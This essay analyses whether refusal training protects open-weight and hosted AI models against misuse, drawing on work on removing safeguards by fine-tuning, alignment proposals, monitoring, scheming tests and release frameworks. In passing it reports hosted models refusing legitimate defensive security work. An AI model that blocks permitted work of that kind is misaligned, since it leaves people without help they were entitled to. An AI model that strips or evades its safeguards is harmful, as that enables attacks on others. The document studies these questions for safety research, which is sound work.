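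A phishing email is their clearest case. It may mention a close deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment. Nothing in the text is malicious, and plenty of legitimate emails read the same way. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model never sees, so the model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about biology. Most of the questions a bioterrorist would need to ask concern growing cells or obtaining materials, and biologists ask them every day. Disinformation doesn't require false statements. They cite research which found that misleading but true information did 50 times as much as false information to make people on social media hesitant about vaccines. Someone could therefore ask an honest model to summarise real news stories and then add the misleading context himself.

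If this is right, it undermines monitoring by the host as well as refusal training. A criminal who never asks for anything a model would refuse has no need to remove its safety training, and a host that reads his requests sees only ordinary work. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore suggest that open and closed release may not differ much in safety. They want most defences placed where the attack arrives. Email scanners and lists of malicious links, for example, work equally well against phishing written by a person, a hosted model or a model whose safety training has been removed.

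*On the Meaning of AI Safety* supports this argument by drawing on safety engineering, in which safety is a property of a whole system in its technical, physical and social setting. By that standard, an engineer could not certify a set of weights as safe without knowing the system they will be used in, just as an engineer could not certify a steel beam without knowing the building.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them. They first listed intimate images of adults made without consent as another exception, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that the model cannot determine whether the person consented. A developer can still have its model refuse all nudity, which inconveniences honest users less than refusing to write emails would. They add that a developer can try to enforce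 such a rule in the model "at least for closed models". They thus concede something to the argument about access, because a crude but useful refusal lasts only where users cannot remove it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's observation that the model lacks context also fits badly with the suggestion that release mode matters little, because a host has some of that context. It can look at hundreds of requests from one account, check who is paying, and reopen the records when an attack comes to light. They call this a notable potential advantage of closed models, and consider it much easier to review an account after the fact than to make a model judge each request correctly. In early 2024, however, they found hardly any public evidence on how well such review worked.

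Newer evidence supports both sides in part. Anthropic found the dating-app fraud by looking at the whole operation, which nobody could have done if the model had been running on the fraudsters' own computers. In the biological cases, however, even a host with the full text of a grant application often could not tell medicine from weapons research, as Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about biology has held up less well than the rest of their essay. They played down the danger of models in this field partly because the information was already on the internet. OpenAI's fine-tuned gpt-oss later outscored experts on long written questions about creating a biological threat, so by 2025 a model could do more than retrieve information already online. It still did worse than experts at laboratory troubleshooting, the kind of practical work that Narayanan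 and Kapoor thought was the real difficulty.

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, accepts several of Narayanan and Kapoor's points but rejects the general rule. Some safety measures belong in the model, and others belong in the system around it or the setting where people use it. Finding the best place for each takes skill, and O'Keefe thinks that blanket statements ruling out either approach do not help. The disagreement is smaller than the two titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor also say that aligning models is not useless. Alignment matters for requests that are plainly harmful. Someone who asks outright how to build a bomb has supplied all the context needed to recognise the harm, and refusal is then the easiest defence available.

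One objection to the claim that access decides everything is that some of a developer's controls remain after an open release. *Position* (2026), a paper about keeping control of a model's capabilities separate from aligning it with people's preferences, describes three layers of control: the choice of training data, interventions in the weights or internal representations, and guardrails around the finished system. Each layer fails in its own way when used alone, so the paper recommends combining them. An open release removes only the guardrails outright. It makes interventions in the weights easy to undo, but leaves the choice of training data in place.

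### The 2026 dispute over open weights

By the summer of 2026, this had become a question for governments. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration weighed sanctions against Chinese laboratories that it suspected of copying American ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), asking policymakers to avoid premature restrictions. OpenAI and Google signed later. Microsoft's updated copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 270 signatories as of 3 August.

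The signatories do not dispute that anyone can modify published weights. They write that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that the original developer loses control of them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They weigh these risks against the benefits of open weights and the risks of closed models. They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability to detect and simulate attacks, and that outside researchers can find and repair faults in open-weight models. They add that closed models can also be breached or misused, or fail in ways that outsiders never see. If everybody depends on a few closed models, each is a single point of failure.

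The signatories had a good example in that month's attack on Hugging Face, when the company's investigators had to use an open-weight model because a hosted one refused to help. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* adds that several security researchers had already complained that the guardrails on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 blocked defensive work.

Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only leading AI laboratory that declined to sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded in a post Anthropic published on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He wrote that models with dangerous capabilities may be riskier when their weights are open, because it is very hard to put guardrails on them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw them.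 But he thought banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, because people planning an attack are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

Amodei disagreed with the letter on whether wide access favours defenders. He expected biology to favour the attacker heavily, because a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, whereas producing and distributing a vaccine takes years even in the best case. He wanted mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and wanted to use the results rather than prior opinion to decide whether open weights add risk. He also mentioned research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training, which might make open-weight models safer.

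Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open-weight models, and Anthropic sells access to hosted ones. But OpenAI and Google signed the letter even though they also depend on hosted models, so commercial interest does not explain every position.

The letter and the response largely agree about misuse robustness but disagree about the broader question of whether a model does more good than harm. A model that is easy to misuse can still do more good, for instance if it helps network defenders more than attackers. The balance probably differs by subject. The Hugging Face case shows that network defenders sometimes need a model that does not refuse, while Amodei's worry about slow defences applies more strongly to biology. The argument about access covers only how hard it is for a person with harmful aims to get help, not whether the benefits outweigh the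 harm.

The letter's point about concentration is an old objection to structured access. Shevlane expected critics to say that it gives developers too much power, particularly when they both sell the service and set its terms. He answered that governments could regulate decisions about access, or that an independent body could host models for many developers and set common rules. He also doubted that handing out a technology distributes power. Handcuffs are easy to buy, but the police gain far more from them than others do, because only the police have the authority to arrest people. This is a fair reply to the idea that open weights make society more equal, but a weaker one to the case of a hospital that cannot work when its only supplier changes the rules. The independent body he proposed would also be another single point of failure.

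The blogger Scott Alexander accepts the argument about access but still opposes an early ban. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he writes that anybody can download the weights of a model trained not to hack and retrain it to hack. But he expects misuse to start small, with criminals causing some expensive damage or a bioterrorist killing two people instead of one, and he expects governments to react strongly once it does. He would save political effort for dangers that give no such warning, such as an AI that hides its intentions until it can win.

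Alexander admits that AI might improve so quickly, and bioterrorism might be so rare, that no small attack comes before a large one. Even if a small attack did come first, a ban adopted after it would stop later releases but could not recall the model used in the attack, or any other model published before the ban. Waiting for a warning would therefore work only if society could indefinitely tolerate the worst possible use of the model involved.

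### Testing the premises

The best supported of the three premises is that anyone who has the weights can remove refusals cheaply. Removing them from the largest models costs more, but as the worked example shows, the extra cost offers little protection when one person can pay it and share the modified model with everyone else.

The second premise generalizes from past failures, which cannot by themselves prove that the next method will fail too. The generalization is stronger because the failures have an explanation. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests without removing the knowledge needed to answer them, so any new method that works the same way is likely to have the same weakness.

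That explanation also implies that the induction does not extend to data filtering, which removes the knowledge itself and, at least for broad scientific fields, resists hostile fine-tuning much better. Data filtering is a training method that changes misuse robustness even under open release, so the conclusion that training does not matter is too strong.

Shevlane had already discussed a version of the same idea that is less precise than filtering. In 2019 OpenAI at first published only the smaller GPT-2 models, which wrote less convincing fake news. They were also worse at everything else, which made them less useful to honest users.

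The premise about hosting is only that a host *can* provide strong protection, and hosts differ widely in what they actually do. OpenAI's checks missed every malicious model that Egler and colleagues made, and one company hosts models because they no longer refuse. In the worked example, results for hosted models range from 95 people to 947. A developer that announces a hosted release has therefore not yet shown that it provides any protection.

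Release mode is also a poor guide to the safeguards a particular user faces. Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, points out that people often use open-weight models through a company that runs them in the cloud, often the developer itself. The company's customers can face much the same safeguards as customers of a closed model, though customers it bans can still download the weights.

A developer's release choice may not settle how easily people can get a dangerous ability. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly. In the last row of the table, the host's safeguards are as good as in the first, but most of the people it turns away get help elsewhere. The host's model is still as hard to misuse, but most of the public benefit of keeping it that way is gone. Estimates of marginal risk are meant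 to capture this.

The conclusion would not follow even if all three premises were true without qualification. They show that refusal training fails when users can change the weights, but not that it has no effect when users can't. In the example, better refusal training cuts the number of people who get help from a hosted model from 182 to 95 and makes no difference to the open one. Release mode there determines whether this kind of training has any effect, but the training still makes the hosted model more robust.

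The conclusion also leaves out what the model can do. A model too weak to help with a crime is robust under any release mode, with or without refusals. Toh and Jain use this in their proposal for tiers of access. They would deliberately limit the abilities of models meant for teaching, publish the weights and let people use them anonymously. Only vetted organisations could use a leading model, and their access would be recorded. Between these extremes, they would narrow access to any model whose safeguards someone had shown to be removable. Given the experiments described so far, that would apply to almost every open-weight model that relies on refusals.

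Developers have to measure how weak a model is with its refusals turned off, and the answer depends on the subject. A small model may be useless in virology but good enough to write scam messages in twenty languages.

### The version that survives

A narrower claim withstands these objections. If a model has the knowledge or skill to help someone cause serious harm, refusal training protects against misuse only while the people who want that help can neither change its weights nor get a modified copy.

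For a hosted model, refusal training is one useful layer of protection among several, and its quality matters. For an open-weight model, refusals still stop casual users and prevent accidents, but they add almost nothing against a person willing to download a version with the refusals removed. A developer who wants to publish weights and prevent misuse has to limit what the model can do. So far, the evidence that training can do this selectively comes mainly from filtering whole scientific fields out of the training data.

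The claim applies to requests that a model or a host could recognise as harmful. When a request looks innocent, as with Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing email, refusals help little under any release mode, and hosting helps only if the host can detect a pattern of misuse across many requests. Most of the protection then has to come from email scanners, software patches and checks by suppliers of biological materials.

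A new kind of refusal training could still disprove the claim. It would have to withstand attacks by people other than its inventors while leaving the model good enough that others would want it. In the example, it would also have to leave only about one would-be misuser in 100,000 able and willing to remove it, and deter the hobbyists too.

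## Whether evaluations of alignment proposals should state deployment assumptions

Alignment researchers have a good reason to leave misuse out of their evaluations. Many of them call an AI "aligned" if it is trying to do what its operator wants, and by that definition an AI that helps its operator poison someone when asked is aligned.

### The case against

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), Paul Christiano calls an AI, A, aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do."

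The definition covers motives, not knowledge or ability. Christiano compares an aligned AI to a human assistant who tries their best to do what a person, H, wants but may still misunderstand an instruction or miss a side effect. An AI that buys apples because it believes H likes them is still aligned even if H prefers oranges. Teaching it more about H would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

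The definition does not require H to have good aims. If H is a poisoner and the AI sincerely tries to help, the AI is aligned with H. The result may be terrible, but the training worked as proposed, so on this view an evaluator should not count the result against the proposal.

Christiano also kept the definition narrow because a broader one would include problems that he considered much less urgent and likely to need totally different techniques. He was writing about an AI's mistakes, including moral ones, but his point about techniques also applies to misuse. Banning accounts, checking customers' identities and protecting a data centre from thieves have little in common with choosing a training objective.

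His note on terminology supports the same division. He had earlier written about "the AI control problem", which covers any way of coping with an AI whose preferences differ from its operator's, including locking it in a secure box. Alignment covers only attempts to avoid that difference in preferences, so it excludes the box. Restricting who may use a model also works from outside the model, so it seems to belong to a field other than alignment.

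Another objection is that evaluations of alignment proposals are speculative enough already. Hubinger repeatedly calls the questions he is trying to answer very open. Guessing how a company would release a model that nobody has built yet might have made his paper longer without making it more informative.

### What the definition leaves open

An evaluator who uses Christiano's definition still has to say who H is. When a model with refusal training refuses to help a poisoner, it is doing what the developer wants, so H must be the developer. If the poisoner downloads the weights and removes the refusals, the model does what he wants instead, and by the definition it is now aligned with him rather than the developer. An evaluator who reports only that a proposal produces an aligned AI leaves out whom the AI is aligned with, which is what matters most to everyone else.

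In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Christiano kept the definition but used the more specific name "intent alignment". His example of a bad outcome was an AI that works at cross purposes to humanity, perhaps because it wants a lot of paperclips. The example fits the definition as long as the operator wants roughly what humanity wants. If the operator were a criminal, an AI could be perfectly intent aligned and still work against nearly everyone.

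Hubinger's goal is also broader than Christiano's definition requires. His title refers to building *safe* advanced AI, and he wants a system that both avoids catastrophe and substantially reduces existential risk, the danger of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. He suggests that such a system could show others how to build safe AI, help with alignment research, or give its owners a decisive strategic advantage. The last of these depends on an unstated assumption that the owners keep the weights private, since publishing them would give the same advantage to anyone with enough hardware.

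There are reasons to ask about release besides misuse. The formula for ordinary fine-tuning contains no term for a model's earlier behaviour or motives. Outer alignment concerns the developer's training objective, and inner alignment concerns the developer's training procedure. Anyone who trains the model further can replace both, so judgements that are true of the original weights may not hold for the model people actually use.

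This can be written more exactly. Let θ be the released weights and S(θ) the model's score on some alignment criterion. Let R(θ, b) be the set of all models that a person with budget b can make from θ, including θ itself. The score that matters after an open release is then

lowest S(θ′) among all θ′ in R(θ, b)

With a budget of zero, the set contains only θ, and the score does not change. A larger budget adds models to the set, so the score can only fall or stay the same. If the developer hosts the model and offers no fine-tuning, only someone who steals the model can add to the set. A fine-tuning service adds the models that get past the host's checks.

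The evidence for this argument is much stronger for refusals than for intentions. Experimenters have measured how often modified models help with harmful requests, but nobody has built an AI of the kind Hubinger had in mind and verified its motives, let alone tested whether they survive fine-tuning. Good intentions might be harder to remove than refusals, which mostly depend on the first few words of a reply. Until someone shows that they are, a claim that a model is aligned should cover only the weights that the developer examined.

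Hubinger describes a closely related problem, in which a model that thinks only about science might create another model that thinks about other things. He notes that every inner alignment scheme has trouble extending a safety guarantee from one model to the models it creates. People can also create new models from an old one, and a guarantee about the old model is just as hard to extend to those.

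Tamper resistance is also in tension with what alignment researchers want from an AI. Hubinger hopes for a "corrigible" system, one that tolerates corrections from people or even helps with them. A tamper-resistant model is meant to be hard to change, and defences such as TAR cannot recognise the developer. The developer could keep an unprotected copy to correct and release only the resistant one, but the proposal would then need to specify who gets which copy, which is a deployment assumption.

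### Four proposals under two release modes

The table below re-scores four of the 2020 proposals under hosted and open release. The analysis is this reference's, since Hubinger did not compare release modes. "Hosted" here means the team keeps the weights and outsiders cannot fine-tune them.

| Proposal | Hosted release | Open release | Scores that change under open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | The team chooses the people who take part in training and inspects new versions | Anyone can continue the training with other people and skip the inspection | Outer alignment, inner alignment |
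| Debate | Users get the answer that the first debater defends | Users can also run the second debater, or retrain the model | Outer alignment, inner alignment |
| Microscope AI | Outsiders get findings, and the model never acts | Anyone can question the model directly or train it to act | Inner alignment, performance competitiveness |
| STEM AI | The team confines the model to science, engineering and mathematics | Anyone can train it on other subjects, including people | Inner alignment, performance competitiveness |

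In amplification, each new model learns to imitate a person who has the previous model's help. Hubinger considers a version in which a person, helped by an earlier model, regularly checks the new model for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour. He hopes for outer alignment because the imitated behaviour comes entirely from people, "and since we can control what those humans do", the team can try to make it safe. Someone else with the weights could run another round with people they chose, and nobody would inspect the result.

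A less obvious weakness of debate is that it trains a model to argue for falsehoods in front of a human judge. Hubinger points out that the second debater has to defend an answer it rates as less likely to be right. A host can show users only the first debater's answer, but both debaters are copies of one model, so someone who has the weights can run the second debater without any fine-tuning and could use it to write propaganda.

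The microscope AI and STEM AI proposals already limit how the model is used. In microscope AI, the team trains a model to predict data, checks that it does nothing beyond predicting, and studies its internal workings to learn what it has found. People then make the decisions. Hubinger notes that this limit may make microscope AI less performance-competitive, because many jobs may need an AI that acts, but he does not ask who would enforce it.

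An outsider with the weights doesn't have to respect the limit. He could ask the model which action would best achieve a goal, and Hubinger thinks a model can probably answer that kind of question only by doing some planning of its own. The outsider could also train the model to act, which would make it useful for more jobs and raise its performance score, but the argument for its safety would no longer apply.

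Even a well-enforced limit on action wouldn't restrict what people learn from microscope AI. A model trained on data about viruses might reveal how to make one more dangerous, and the people studying it would have to decide what to publish. Microscope AI is safest against misuse when outsiders get neither the weights nor an API, only findings that the team has reviewed.

STEM AI learns only from abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, so that it never learns how people think and is less able to trick them. This filters a very broad field out of the training data, and filtering of this kind has best survived hostile fine-tuning in experiments. But a virology filter protects partly because accurate virology text is hard to find and check, whereas the internet is full of text about people. An outsider would need a lot of computing power to teach the model about people, but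 no rare data.

STEM AI may be the most worrying of the four in terms of misuse. Its training strengthens its abilities in the subjects a weapons developer would care about. It would also have too little knowledge of people to tell a vaccine researcher's request from a poisoner's, so under hosted release the host would have to do this without the model's help.

Open release changes the alignment scores for different reasons in the two halves of the table. For amplification and debate, Hubinger hoped that the training objective would be good, but an outsider can replace that objective. He thought that microscope AI and STEM AI were probably not outer aligned, and that they relied on inspection to keep them from pursuing dangerous aims. Open release leaves their poor outer alignment scores unchanged but removes the inspection meant to compensate for them.

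Training competitiveness is the same in every row because publishing the weights does not change what the training cost. Publishing does reduce the lead over rivals that the team was trying to protect, which would matter for its next model. The team could also spend more on training to make the published weights tamper-resistant. That would lower the training score and, if the method weakened the model as TAR did, the performance score too.

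### Three remedies

The simplest change to Hubinger's scheme would be to add misuse robustness as a fifth criterion. Readers would be unlikely to overlook it, and researchers would have to discuss misuse for every proposal. But each proposal would need a different score for each release mode. In the earlier example of 1,000 would-be misusers, the same refusal training protected a hosted model far better than an open one. Reporting a single score would mean leaving out one of these results or averaging them, and the average would not be accurate for either release.

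A fifth criterion would also do little to help researchers choose between proposals. None of the four proposals in the table would stop a person with the weights from using the model's dangerous knowledge, so all four would score similarly badly under open release. Their inner alignment scores would still appear to apply to any copy of the model. Christiano's objection is also strongest here, because a fifth criterion would count misuse against a proposal that only set out to give an AI the right motives.

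Evaluators could instead attach a condition to every score, for example "inner aligned, provided that nobody outside the team can change the weights". This respects the narrow definition of alignment, since the condition identifies the model to which the score applies and does not penalise a proposal for misuse. It also answers the complaint about speculation, because evaluators only have to state the assumptions behind the score and need not predict how a company will release the model.

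Stating deployment assumptions would take little extra work. Hubinger judged eleven proposals on four criteria, but one condition per proposal would cover most of the 44 scores. The conditions could become boilerplate, though, which readers would soon skip if every paper said that its results assume secure weights. Stating the assumption also would not stop a developer from building on the proposal and publishing the weights anyway.

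The remaining option is to leave alignment proposals as they are and review each model when a developer wants to release it. The reviewer can then attack a real model with current methods of removing safeguards and compare it with rival models. Nobody could do this in 2020 for proposals that existed only on paper. A review can also delay a release, unlike a sentence in a research paper.

But a release review comes late. By then the developer has chosen the training data, and if the model has learned too much about viruses, filtering that material out would mean retraining from scratch. The developer has also paid for the training and probably announced a release date. Such a review wouldn't help a researcher compare alignment proposals, because there is nothing to release yet.

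Conditions and reviews work best together because each covers a stage the other misses. If a proposal lists hosted weights as a condition of its inner alignment score, a reviewer who sees a plan for open release knows at once that the score no longer applies. Without that condition, the reviewer has to infer the assumption from the proposal's details, as in the table above. The fifth criterion would add little to this combination.

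### Contents of a deployment statement

A useful condition has to be more specific than "assuming secure deployment". A short deployment statement would cover:

- who holds the weights, including any cloud company that runs the model for the developer;
- who may fine-tune the model, and what checks they have to pass;
- whether the developer can withdraw access, and how quickly;
- which kinds of thief the developer expects its security to stop;
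- how much money, data and skill the assumed attacker has.

For amplification, the statement of deployment assumptions might read: "These scores assume that the weights stay with the team that trained them, on servers that a criminal group could not break into. Nobody else may fine-tune the model, and the team can cut off any user within a day. We have not considered theft by a government." A reader can see from this that selling fine-tuning to customers would require new scores.

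The attacker's budget is the hardest deployment assumption to state, because one person can modify a model and another can misuse it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a framework from the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai for deciding when to release weights, describes four types of attacker. Ordinary users rely on published jailbreaks and ready-made tools. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single server, professional teams can retrain all of its weights, and a few well-resourced groups have money, data and computing comparable to those of the model's developer.

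Tse and colleagues think the interaction between these groups matters more than any one group, because a professional team can remove a model's safety training and publish the result for ordinary users. For an open release, the statement should therefore assume the budget of the best-equipped group that might share its work, which could be far larger than a typical criminal's. A well-resourced group that keeps its version secret needs a separate entry, since it may be able to do more harm on its own.

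For a hosted model that users can't fine-tune, the statement of deployment assumptions needs one budget for an attacker who tries to steal the weights and another for a user who attacks through prompts. A government might spend millions to steal the weights, while a user writing prompts may have only an evening and a free account.

### What release reviews already cover

Tse and colleagues identify which safety measures depend on the developer keeping control of a model, much as a deployment statement would for alignment proposals. They started from a general framework that Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab published in July 2026, and found that many of its procedures assume the developer can restrict access, monitor use or undo a release. For models of intermediate risk, for example, that framework relied on checking customers' identities, filtering API inputs and outputs, and overseeing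 where people deploy the model. All of these fail once the weights are public. Tse and colleagues' framework marks the procedures that assume such control and proposes replacements that do not need it.

Under the framework, developers should consider the range of models that others could make from the released weights, much like the set R(θ, b) above. Tse and colleagues call worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open release. They also recommend retesting the affected parts of a model whenever the release mode changes. A hosted model's passing result on safety tests would not automatically carry over if the developer later decided to publish the weights.

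The results then place a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights because the risk is acceptable even for versions without safeguards. In the yellow zone, it should release the model in stages, offer only hosted access, or restrict it to approved users. In the red zone, it should suspend the release. An open-weight model reaches the more restrictive zones at a lower ability than a hosted one, because the developer has fewer ways to limit the damage after release.

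The framework gives no formula for drawing these lines. Tse and colleagues ask for an overall judgement about where people will use the model, who might attack with it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. A country that screens orders for synthetic DNA could therefore accept a model that another country should not. Because this is a judgement, two reviewers could also reach different decisions from the same tests. Z.ai publishes open-weight models, so it has an interest in where the lines are drawn, though the testing it recommends goes beyond what most open-weight developers have reported.

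A more important gap for alignment is that Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Hubinger was most concerned about loss of control, in which an AI acts against people's wishes and they cannot stop it. A reviewer who follows the framework would find out whether a modified model can help with a weapon, but might not check whether it still has the aims its developer tried to give it. Tse and colleagues say they will add the risk if evidence appears, but it is unlikely to appear soon if developers test their modified models only for misuse.

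*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) sets out priorities from a May 2026 meeting in Singapore, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. One is to test open-weight models for worst-case misuse, including deliberate retraining for harm, before developers release them. The report calls careful filtering of training data currently the hardest safeguard to remove, and adds that society also has to prepare for misuse because prevention will sometimes fail.

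The Singapore document is a research agenda and explicitly not a policy, so it does not oblige any developer to run such a test. Whether to test for tampering is still mostly up to each developer. The document's contributors write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. Özcan and colleagues also found no commonly adopted standards for when or how to release advanced models openly.

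### Which developers report tampering tests

In March 2026, Casper and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. They also surveyed the documentation for ten popular language models of 2025, each from a different organisation, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Six of the ten reports mentioned choosing training data for safety. Only OpenAI's described tampering tests, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training or a staged release.

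Casper and colleagues warn that "no mention" does not mean a developer did nothing. A company might test its model and keep the results private, perhaps to avoid helping attackers, but outsiders cannot rely on a test that nobody has described.

The claim about gpt-oss no longer holds. On 15 July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, a model that handles text, images and sound, and published its weights under a permissive licence (Thinking Machines, *Inkling Model Card*, 2026). Later that month, the company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* described fine-tuning Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then testing them on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber tasks. The altered models remained comparable to existing open-weight models, and the company used this result in deciding to publish. NVIDIA's developer page for the model, *thinkingmachines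 inkling*, confirms that the safety tests preceded release and included versions with suppressed refusals.

It is fair to say that two developers have now reported such tests, which is still very few. A strict count of frontier models might leave only gpt-oss, since Thinking Machines itself says that Inkling is not among the most capable models. But the survey by Casper's group included a model with only 8 billion weights, so it would be odd to exclude Inkling on grounds of ability.

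OpenAI's test was more demanding because OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to be more skilled, while Thinking Machines describes training only for compliance. The Inkling result is therefore better evidence of what Inkling could already do than of what a well-funded attacker could add, and Thinking Machines doesn't state the assumed attacker's budget. A statement of deployment assumptions would have made this difference between the tests easy to see.

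Both companies decided to publish, and neither has said publicly what result would have stopped it from doing so. Thinking Machines says it still has to work out what evidence should justify each step towards open weights, and it plans to publish its conditions for stopping.

Z.ai's documentation for GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the five kinds of safeguard that Casper and colleagues looked for in their survey. With GLM-5.3, in August 2026, the company let approved security partners evaluate the model first, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues present this as an example of staged release but do not mention a fine-tuning test. By September, another company was selling access to a version of the model without safeguards. The staged release gave security partners some time to prepare, but it didn't make the published model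 harder to modify.

Some developers of hosted models already publish parts of a deployment statement. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* gives the evidence behind the decision to launch Muse Spark, a model Meta hosts, and has a section on how the company protects the weights from theft. Readers of an alignment proposal would also need to know about protection against theft, among other things.

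Neither OpenAI nor Thinking Machines has reported testing whether fine-tuning changes a model's aims. Thinking Machines gave Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, early access to Inkling to look for scheming and sabotage. Thinking Machines then tested its own fine-tuned versions for dangerous knowledge and skill, but it does not report testing them for scheming, although anyone who downloads Inkling can fine-tune it. Running Apollo's tests on the fine-tuned versions would directly test whether a favourable alignment result still holds after an open release.
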